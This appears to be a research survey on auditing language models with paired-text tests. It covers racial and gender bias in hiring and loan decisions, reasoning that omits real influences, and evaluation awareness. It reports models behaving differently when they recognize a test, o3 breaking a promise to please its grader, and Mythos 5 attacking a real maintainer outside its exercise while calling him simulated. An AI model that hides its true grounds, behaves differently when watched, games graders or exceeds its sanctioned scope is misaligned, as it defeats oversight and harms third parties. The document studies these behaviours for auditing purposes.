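
The paired-text test, like résumé experiments with human employers, isolates the effect of the name, not the effect of race. A name also signals education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions.

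McNemar's test would not detect the bank's masked rule, because changing applicants' districts flips as many decisions one way as the other. Counting all the flips would expose the rule, but a language model also flips some decisions at random, so the auditor would first have to submit unchanged texts repeatedly to measure how often that happens.

### A more realistic employer

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most bias from paired-text tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this held for prompts closer to those an employer might write. They gave models 111 résumés from IT workers, signalled race and gender through names and pronouns, and always included one of four instructions against discrimination.

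With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed those gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

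The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases on Meta's page about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction.

The models also accepted fewer candidates with the realistic prompts than with the bare one. Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 86% to 54%. The bare prompt may have hidden an existing preference because it left so few candidates near the cut-off.

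In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The four open models they tested favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, so an employer would not have removed the influence by deleting names from résumés.

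The researchers checked the written reasoning of three commercial models in conditions where their decisions showed significant gaps. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a ground for those decisions. The researchers then studied Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. They again found no acknowledgement of race or gender in its reasoning about the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped.

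In one case where the decision flipped, the model saw the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended interviewing Williams, reasoning that a career in military and government IT was transferable, but rejected Baker, treating the same career as a weakness. A single pair could flip by chance, so the evidence that names influenced the decisions comes from the overall gap. The stated reasons may also have played a real part, because the name could have changed how much weight the model gave to military experience, but the reasoning does not explain why that weight changed.

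### Moving every candidate to a neutral midpoint

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. They used a separate set of artificial scenarios, with names and other markers of race and gender, and proceeded as follows:

1. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other.
2. Scale the difference by how much each activation normally varies, and shorten it to length 1. This gives a direction u.
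3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation vector v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the two groups average 6 and 2 along u, the edit sets every candidate's value to 4. The researchers applied it for race and gender together, at every word and in every layer. Ordinary erasure, which sets the value to zero, had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

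The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the Gemma-3 models.

Moving candidates along the race direction also shrank the gap between candidates from different colleges, which is the best evidence that the models had reacted to race. The researchers had derived that direction from names, not colleges. If the models had considered Howard more prestigious than Georgetown, the change should have left most of that preference intact.

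This does not prove the point, because names also carry associations with class and education, and a direction derived from names may capture those too. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they cannot show race is the only mechanism. The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%, more than was needed to close gaps of 12 points or less. Repeating the edit with random directions, as Jiang did for erasure, would provide a control.

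A direction derived from one kind of cue may not cover others. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for neurons linked to race in three open models reading clinical notes. The neurons they found using explicit statements of race only partly overlapped with those they found using indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country of origin. For Black patients, the neurons found from explicit statements were associated with words such as "African" and "black", and those found from indirect cues with "Haiti" and "Caribbean". Reversing the effect of selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place.

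### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had language models propose the features to test as well. Their procedure needs only a model's answers, and works as follows:

1. **Propose.** Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and show three from each group to a language model. It lists concepts that might sway a decision, without seeing any decisions.
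2. **Edit.** Have a second model write two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it. Another model discards concepts whose edits change too much else.
3. **Screen.** Drop any concept that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.
4. **Compare.** Run the tested model on both versions and apply McNemar's test to the flipped decisions.
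5. **Correct.** Divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of concepts tested, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 100 concepts, each must reach 0.05%.
6. **Read the reasoning.** Keep a concept only if the model cites it in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

Without the correction, a search through 100 harmless concepts at the 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms. The procedure saves money by starting with a small sample and enlarging it in stages, stopping early if the evidence for a concept is overwhelming or has little chance of becoming significant.

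The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed within a pair, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one such pair, it rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

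The search also rediscovered the preferences for women and for Black candidates that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand. Every gender influence it flagged favoured women, and every racial one favoured minority applicants. Most of the gaps were between 2 and 5 points. Some influences were new:

| Influence | Task | Models affected | Size in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rather than casual writing | Loans | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 |
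| Fluent rather than faulty English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5, 4.8 and 2.1 |
| Ability to speak Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |

Gemma 3 27B evaluated a casual and a formal request for a $73,937 holiday loan, with the same applicant income and credit score in both. Its reasoning for the casual request described the loan's purpose as a serious warning sign, while its reasoning for the formal request concluded that the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. Its reasoning cited writing style in 2.4% of the cases where the decision flipped between versions.

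To test the procedure on cases with known answers, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular concepts. The procedure caught 34 of the 40 cases where they also told the model to hide the preference, and correctly excluded all 40 where they told it to state the preference.

### What counts as stated

The 30% threshold is a convention, and it counts an influence as unverbalized even if the model cites it in a quarter of flipped cases, often enough that a reader of the reasoning would soon notice it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that most concepts were cited either often or hardly at all, so a somewhat different threshold would have changed few results. The model that judged whether the reasoning cited a concept agreed with human readers 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the model tended to count a concept as cited when the readers did not.

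A more serious weakness is that the search counts a concept as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions sometimes described them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search found no unverbalized influences on its admissions decisions, largely because it had screened out 87% of the concepts as already stated. The model's reasoning could still be misleading, because its decisions may shift with a trait that the reasoning dismisses as irrelevant, and the search excludes such traits by design.

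The opposite error occurs when the reasoning cites a proxy. A model might give an applicant's club membership as its reason when the club matters only because it reveals ethnicity. The search treats ethnicity as unstated, but a human reader might accept club membership as the whole explanation.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether the shift is wrong. Speaking Spanish could help an employee serve customers, even if it isn't in the job description. Fluent English is weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, and penalizing applicants who lack it could disadvantage immigrants. Religion is easier to judge, because lenders have no legitimate use for it. A preference for a minority is also based on a protected attribute, and Gao and colleagues argue that a hiring tool should not favour either group.

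### Working out who wrote a text

A model's decision could depend on the formality of the writing itself, or on the education, age or class that the model infers from it. Language models can often infer such unstated attributes from text.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify ethnicity and gender from anonymized Singaporean résumés. They started with 100 résumés, left out names, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect identification. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. For Gemini 3 Flash, removing the languages cut the ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130, whereas hobbies and activities mattered more for gender.

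The 18 models in the study also tended to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and white men. This shows that the markers affected decisions, but it does not show that the models first inferred ethnicity from them. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as an asset in a country where three-quarters of residents are Chinese.

Other experiments vary how people write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that markers of identity in users' writing changed models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. For example, models recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to match three short texts to their authors. On the one item where a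 young person had written formally, most models chose the wrong author with high confidence. The study is tiny, but it illustrates how formality can act as a proxy for age even when the inference is wrong.

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no demographic cues, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race and background. Several models guessed almost every time, usually choosing male, white, urban and well educated, while GPT-5 almost always declined. These results measure how readily models guess when asked, not how often they guess unprompted.

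Panda and colleagues therefore also compared ordinary answers with answers written for a man or a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to those written for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that a man had asked the question, the average distance was 0.93 from the answers written for a man and 0.96 from those written for a woman. This is weak evidence of a small effect. A model might write by default in a style it associates with men, without inferring anything about the person asking.

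A lender's model might favour formal writing only because it indicates education. An auditor could test this by stating the applicant's education in both the formal and informal versions of the application. If the model does so, formality should then have less effect, just as Prince and Schwarcz expect a proxy to lose its value once the model has the trait itself.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

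A model's stated reasoning can mislead by leaving out a cue that influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into a question. Models usually chose that answer and wrote a justification for it, but almost never included any mention of the suggestion's influence.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how closely bias in a model's reasoning tracks bias in its answers. They gave five small models questions about pairs of people from different social groups. A typical question asks which of the two committed a crime. Sometimes the text provides the answer, and otherwise the correct response is that there isn't enough information. A larger model judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased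 answers was below 0.6 for all 11 kinds of bias, and roughly 0.3 to 0.56 for age, nationality and social class.

These figures probably understate the link, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that contradicted the stereotype or failed to use information in the text. Errors by the model that judged the reasoning would weaken the correlation further. In a separate experiment, supplying unbiased reasoning generally made the answers fairer, while biased reasoning made them less fair. The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, even though it is an unreliable guide to bias.

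Reasoning can also contain warning signs of bias without openly stating a prejudice. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined 257 chains of thought and found some that were logically correct but still ended in a biased answer. *BiasTrace* (2026) labelled several reasoning patterns and checked which ones preceded biased answers. When a model both overthought a question and made assumptions about a group, up to 30% of its answers were biased, more than 40 times the usual rate. Most answers with this pattern were not biased, but an auditor could use such patterns to choose cases for closer testing.

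Asking a model for reasons does not reliably fix the problem either. It removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings but not in another, and Tan and colleagues found that it sometimes made disparities worse. In Rajwal and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning made some models fairer and others less fair.

### Edits that change too much

A paired-text test can mislead when its edits change more than the attribute being tested. Keita and colleagues created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate salaries. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, but also in descriptions, such as "empathetic" for a woman and "decisive" for a man. Estimates for the male versions were 1% to 2.8% higher on average. The researchers then gave both versions the same descriptions in a sample of 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns still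 had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. An auditor who had tested only the full versions would have attributed the whole gap to the name, title and pronouns.

Even a clean edit can change a decision for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job advertisement. Changing the race or gender suggested by a name displaced nearly half of the top five résumés. But swapping one name for another from the same group, adding ten typing errors or removing line breaks sometimes had a comparable effect. Without such control edits, an auditor could mistake the models' general fragility for discrimination.

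Automatically edited texts can be unrealistic. The quality check in Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure removed 42% of the proposed concepts, but some strange texts remained. One pair described a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the loan when the text called him African American, but suspected fraud when it called him Caucasian. Few real janitors report such an income, so this case is weak evidence of how often ethnicity would change a decision on real applications.

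### Results for newer models

The direction of bias has changed as developers have released new models. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a positive gap means a model favoured white or male candidates, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female candidates.

| Model | Race gap in points | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
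| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, shows no statistically significant racial or gender gap. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male candidates. However, Keita and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o-mini gave lower salary estimates for women, so a model can favour women for interviews and still disadvantage them on pay.

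In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the names and asked for ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any measured for race.

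Both studies used short prompts without a company description and mostly switched off the models' reasoning. They therefore do not show whether the newer models would pass the realistic tests that exposed gaps in 2025, or whether the models' reasoning would mention an influence if one appeared.

The new models may also have recognized that they were being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models the same profile under four names and later asked them the purpose of the request, they identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the four candidates equally in every such case, but they did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among candidates of different quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial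 gap. This makes it less likely that the models were fair only because they had recognized the test. However, their answers about the purpose of a request may leave out information encoded in their activations.

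## An agent's beliefs about its situation as hidden grounds for its decisions

Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise their comparison because a model that recognizes a fairness test may behave more fairly during it. The problem is worse with agents, which come across many clues about their situation during long tasks. An agent might obey a rule only because it thinks someone is testing it, or write the kind of code it expects an automatic grader to reward. Such a belief can affect decisions in the way a latent attribute does, even though it isn't a fact about a person.

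*Evaluation awareness* is a model's internal or stated recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers look for its influence with tests much like those for race and sex. The argument for using such tests on agents runs as follows:

1. An auditor can name the feature that may be influencing the agent's decisions.
2. The auditor can vary that feature, or at least measure it, without changing much else.
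3. The agent does not behave differently because an auditor is testing it.
4. A norm determines whether the feature may influence the decision.
5. Therefore, if the decision changes with the feature and the norm rules the feature out, the agent is deciding on forbidden grounds.

A simple loan scorecard comes close to meeting the first four conditions, but all four are in doubt for agents. In the scorecard's case, the law specifies race as a forbidden basis for decisions, an auditor can record or estimate an applicant's race, and the scorecard scores a test application exactly as it would a real one.

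Suppose the bank hands its decisions to an agent that follows the plain rule with real customers but decides by interest alone whenever it recognizes an audit. Switching a real applicant's district would always reverse the decision. If the agent recognizes 90% of the auditor's paired applications as tests, the auditor sees the decision change in only 10% of pairs. A larger sample would make that 10% estimate more precise, but no closer to the 100% rate for real applicants.

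### One name, several beliefs

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) distinguish recognizing an exam-like question from suspecting that someone wrote a request to evaluate the model. They looked for both in the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model remarked that the question was exam-like in 34.5% of answers and never remarked on an intent to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the rates were 0.5% and 14%.

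Beliefs about a test can also push an agent in opposite directions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, point out that an agent may take harmful actions more readily if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, so a test would overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if the agent held back because it thought someone was checking its conduct. An auditor who combined the two beliefs into one measure of test awareness might find no average effect, much as gains and losses cancel under the masked rule.

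The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to attack someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2%. More recent Anthropic models rarely or never tried, but they mentioned a possible test much more often. Their better record could therefore come from better conduct, recognizing the test, or both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that the results of its actions were fabricated, which they were.

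Beliefs can also change during a task. The models often described an online service as real at one point in a run and as simulated at another. An auditor therefore has to choose when to measure a belief, a choice that doesn't arise when measuring an applicant's race.

### Measuring a belief that nobody recorded

Researchers could train probes on X-rays because hospitals had recorded each patient's race and sex, but no record shows whether a model recognized a particular prompt as a test. The auditor knows which prompts came from a benchmark. However, a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and some real users deliberately test models.

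Asking a model whether it recognized a test and reading its reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked after the event, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Between the same versions, the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11% to 2.3%. The reasoning alone would suggest that the newer model recognized fewer tests. However, asking may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios where models act as agents, most of the open models it surveyed stated almost no awareness of being tested.

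Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied how a model represents the belief that it is being evaluated, whether it states that belief, and whether changing the representation changes the statement. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise. They then used this direction to distinguish real users' conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In each of six open models, the best layer reached an AUC above 0.7, though some layers did worse than chance.

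The models seldom stated what the probe detected. A judge model rated 3,000 of each model's answers to the MASK questions on a scale from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers received a 0. Across individual prompts, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the judge's ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher correlation than the probe.

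Steering the activations towards the evaluation side still made some models mention tests more. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, responded irregularly and often produced no text. The direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may simply bring up the topic.

This work resembles the probing and erasure studies of chest X-rays, but those studies checked whether a diagnosis changed. Heidari and colleagues checked only what the models wrote about being tested, so their results do not show whether believing they are being tested changes how the models behave. Their labels are also less reliable than a patient's recorded sex, because MASK questions differ from users' conversations in topic, style and length, and a probe might respond to any of these. Building the direction from matched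 pairs makes this less likely, but they cite Devbunova's (2026) warning that a prompt's format can distort the results of probes for evaluation awareness.

### Steering a model towards its deployment behaviour

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's belief that it is being evaluated changes its behaviour. As Donnelly and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable holds) under evaluation but not in ordinary use, so they knew its correct behaviour in advance. The model also learned to treat any dealings with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When the researchers steered its activations towards deployment, it wrote fewer type hints during tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting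 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the steered model as behaving during a test as it did with real users.

The closest fairness method is the edit by Karvonen and Marks, which moved the model's representation of every job candidate to the same point along a direction for race. They could choose a neutral midpoint because they only wanted race to make no difference. Hua and colleagues instead had to make the model hold a specific belief, that it was in ordinary use.

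They could tell they had succeeded because they had trained the difference in behaviour themselves. Nobody knows in advance how a commercial model acts when it believes no one is testing it. If steering makes such a model more willing to break rules, it may have revealed the model's ordinary behaviour or damaged its judgement. Steering in random directions would again be a useful control.

### A model trained to mark the tests it recognizes

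Hua and colleagues' model had a trained trigger, the fictional company, while ordinary models infer a test from scattered clues. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that did the same but left a record of when it had done so. They started from Qwen3.5-27B and trained it in two stages:

1. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.
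2. They collected its answers, had another model delete any discussion of evaluation or the sign from the reasoning, and trained it to prefer the edited versions.

The sign in the final answer then served as the missing label. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the sign when the instructions identified the model as an X100. WildChat is a collection of real users' conversations.

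| Prompts | No further hint | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Telling the model whether it was facing a test greatly changed how often the sign appeared, which is good evidence that the sign is connected with the idea of evaluation. But without a hint, the sign appeared mostly in response to exam-like formats. It was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked on an exam-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less common where the original model had suspected that someone intended to evaluate it (−0.09).

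Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built all the tools on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. Besides probes, they used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations into words the model is likely to produce, and "activation oracles", which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. On activations from just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, the best lens 0.72 and the best oracle 0.63. On one of the four sets, none clearly beat guessing. These figures overstate the tools' performance, because the researchers tried ten probes and 22 versions of the lens and reported the best.

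They also found a shortcut in their own data. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A probe with a high score on BBH may therefore have detected the opening word.

The direction that Hua and colleagues built from 16 pairs of prompts predicted the sign no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. Yet it was the most effective direction for steering, and steering with it produced the last two columns of the table. In the X-ray studies, a probe could easily detect sex even though the diagnosis hardly depended on it, whereas here a direction could control a behaviour without predicting when it would occur. One possible reason is that steering pushes activations much further along the direction than they normally go.

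Probes may still be able to find unstated awareness, despite the poor scores. Training may have changed how the model represents a test, which would make tools built on the original model less effective. The model also provides the least evidence about agents. In Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios where a model acts for a company, the sign appeared in 0.2% of answers, and in only 0.4% when the instructions stated that it was a test.

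### Does recognizing a test change conduct?

Recognizing a test matters to auditors if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered open models towards or away from test awareness, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests and agreed with stereotypes. The size and even the direction of the change depended on the model.

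Other researchers edited the written reasoning instead of the activations. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But when Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff did the same with open reasoning models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), the answers changed little or not at all.

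These results can all be true. In mediation terms, a remark in the chain of thought is one route from recognizing a test to the answer, and the model's activations may provide others. Deleting the remark blocks only that one route, so a small effect shows that the remark mattered little but leaves open whether the recognition behind it mattered. A model that has learned to behave well on test-like prompts may do so without first writing "this is a test". Steering may affect routes that deleting the remark misses, but it can also change things unrelated to the belief.

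Correlations between stated awareness of being tested and good behaviour are harder still to interpret. Donnelly and colleagues cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. An extreme request could cause both, because it looks artificial and is also easy to refuse. An auditor can rule out such a hidden common cause only by intervening on the model's belief that it is being tested.

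An internal change may also affect behaviour under one setting and not another. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Readings from the model's activations shifted steadily as the share rose. With reasoning switched on, its answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests did not change until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the answers shifted steadily too. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than the others. Kaplan measured the model's general tendencies, not a belief about its situation, but an auditor who finds that evaluation awareness makes no difference when a model reasons at length still has not shown that this holds when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

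### Telling a model that its target is real

An auditor can also try to change an agent's belief by giving it contrary facts. UK AISI did this after a July 2026 incident in which it had given Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and its reasoning described the maintainer as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

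If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should prevent the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the episode. An agent working on a long task periodically receives a summary of its work so far. They took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the response to every action so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

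After about four of these edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. Of the six other models they compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

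This is a paired-text test that varies a statement about the maintainer instead of an applicant's name. In the lending tests, models acted on features that their reasoning left out, whereas here the model gave a reason, that the target was simulated, and removing the support for it made no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task (as far as a model has one) shapes the conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

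An auditor running a résumé test changes the name directly, whereas editing a model's summary only gives the model evidence about its situation, which it can disbelieve. In one of the three runs that continued despite the prohibition, the model reasoned about the contradictions in its summary and went ahead. The edits may have left the model's conduct unchanged because the belief never mattered, or because they changed its answers to questions without changing what it believed while it worked. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to measure the belief during the attack, or change it directly by patching in activations from a run where the model treated the target as real.

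The added statements were also false, because nothing in the replay was real, and a model that noticed this would have had good reason to discount them. Järviniemi and colleagues think this affected Mythos 5 little, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation so often. Opus 5.5 more often raised a different possibility in its reasoning, that its conduct was being tested, which may partly explain why it did not attack.

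### Training opposite beliefs into two copies of a model

A belief that the model acquires in training is harder for it to dismiss as part of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about graders this way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

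Writing the grader's preferences into the prompt did not work reliably. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the preferences of people and graders as facts. These documents never described how models responded, so that the fine-tuned models could not just imitate a described response.

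Changing one belief was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and then adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like the style as well. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that an EU law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted a feature f and the developer wanted its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. With R as the rate at which a copy's work shows f,

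gap = R(grader wants f, developer does not) − R(developer wants f, grader does not).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
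|---|---|---|---|
| Early | broke promise 40% of the time | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | broke promise 87% of the time | 9% | 78 points |

A difference in percentages can understate sensitivity, because a rate of 95% can rise by only five points. Højmark and colleagues therefore used the difference in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], for their main comparison, which covered harmless matters of coding style. On that scale, the gaps in the table are about 0.7 and 4.2. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training, while their preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

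The method also gave sensible results on models with known aims. The researchers trained three models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. In a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the behavior of a second cheating model, which had adopted cheating less fully, shifted far less.

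Of the fairness tests, this is closest to the one by Kilbertus and colleagues, which sets a proxy to different values and checks whether the predictions change. Their test edits an input and leaves the model alone, while Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the model. Fine-tuning has side effects. Both copies of the early version of o3 broke the promise much less often than the unaltered model, perhaps because training on so many documents about honesty had made the subject more salient. Comparing the copies cancels a side effect they share, but not one that affects them differently.

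A small gap is also ambiguous, as in the replay. In some tasks, the fine-tuned models seldom recalled what they had learned about the grader, and a belief the model does not recall cannot affect its work. Because the gap is an average, opposite effects in different tasks can cancel. A large gap shows that the model would act on such a belief about its grader if it held it, but not what the model believes about its graders in ordinary use.

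### Which beliefs may count

In lending, the norm comes from outside the test, because the law forbids decisions based on race whether or not an auditor can detect them. No comparable law forbids an agent to take account of being tested. The usual reason for objecting is that a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. If B is the agent's belief about whether it is in a test and R is its conduct, a strict version of the norm would require

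P(R | do(B = test)) = P(R | do(B = real use)).

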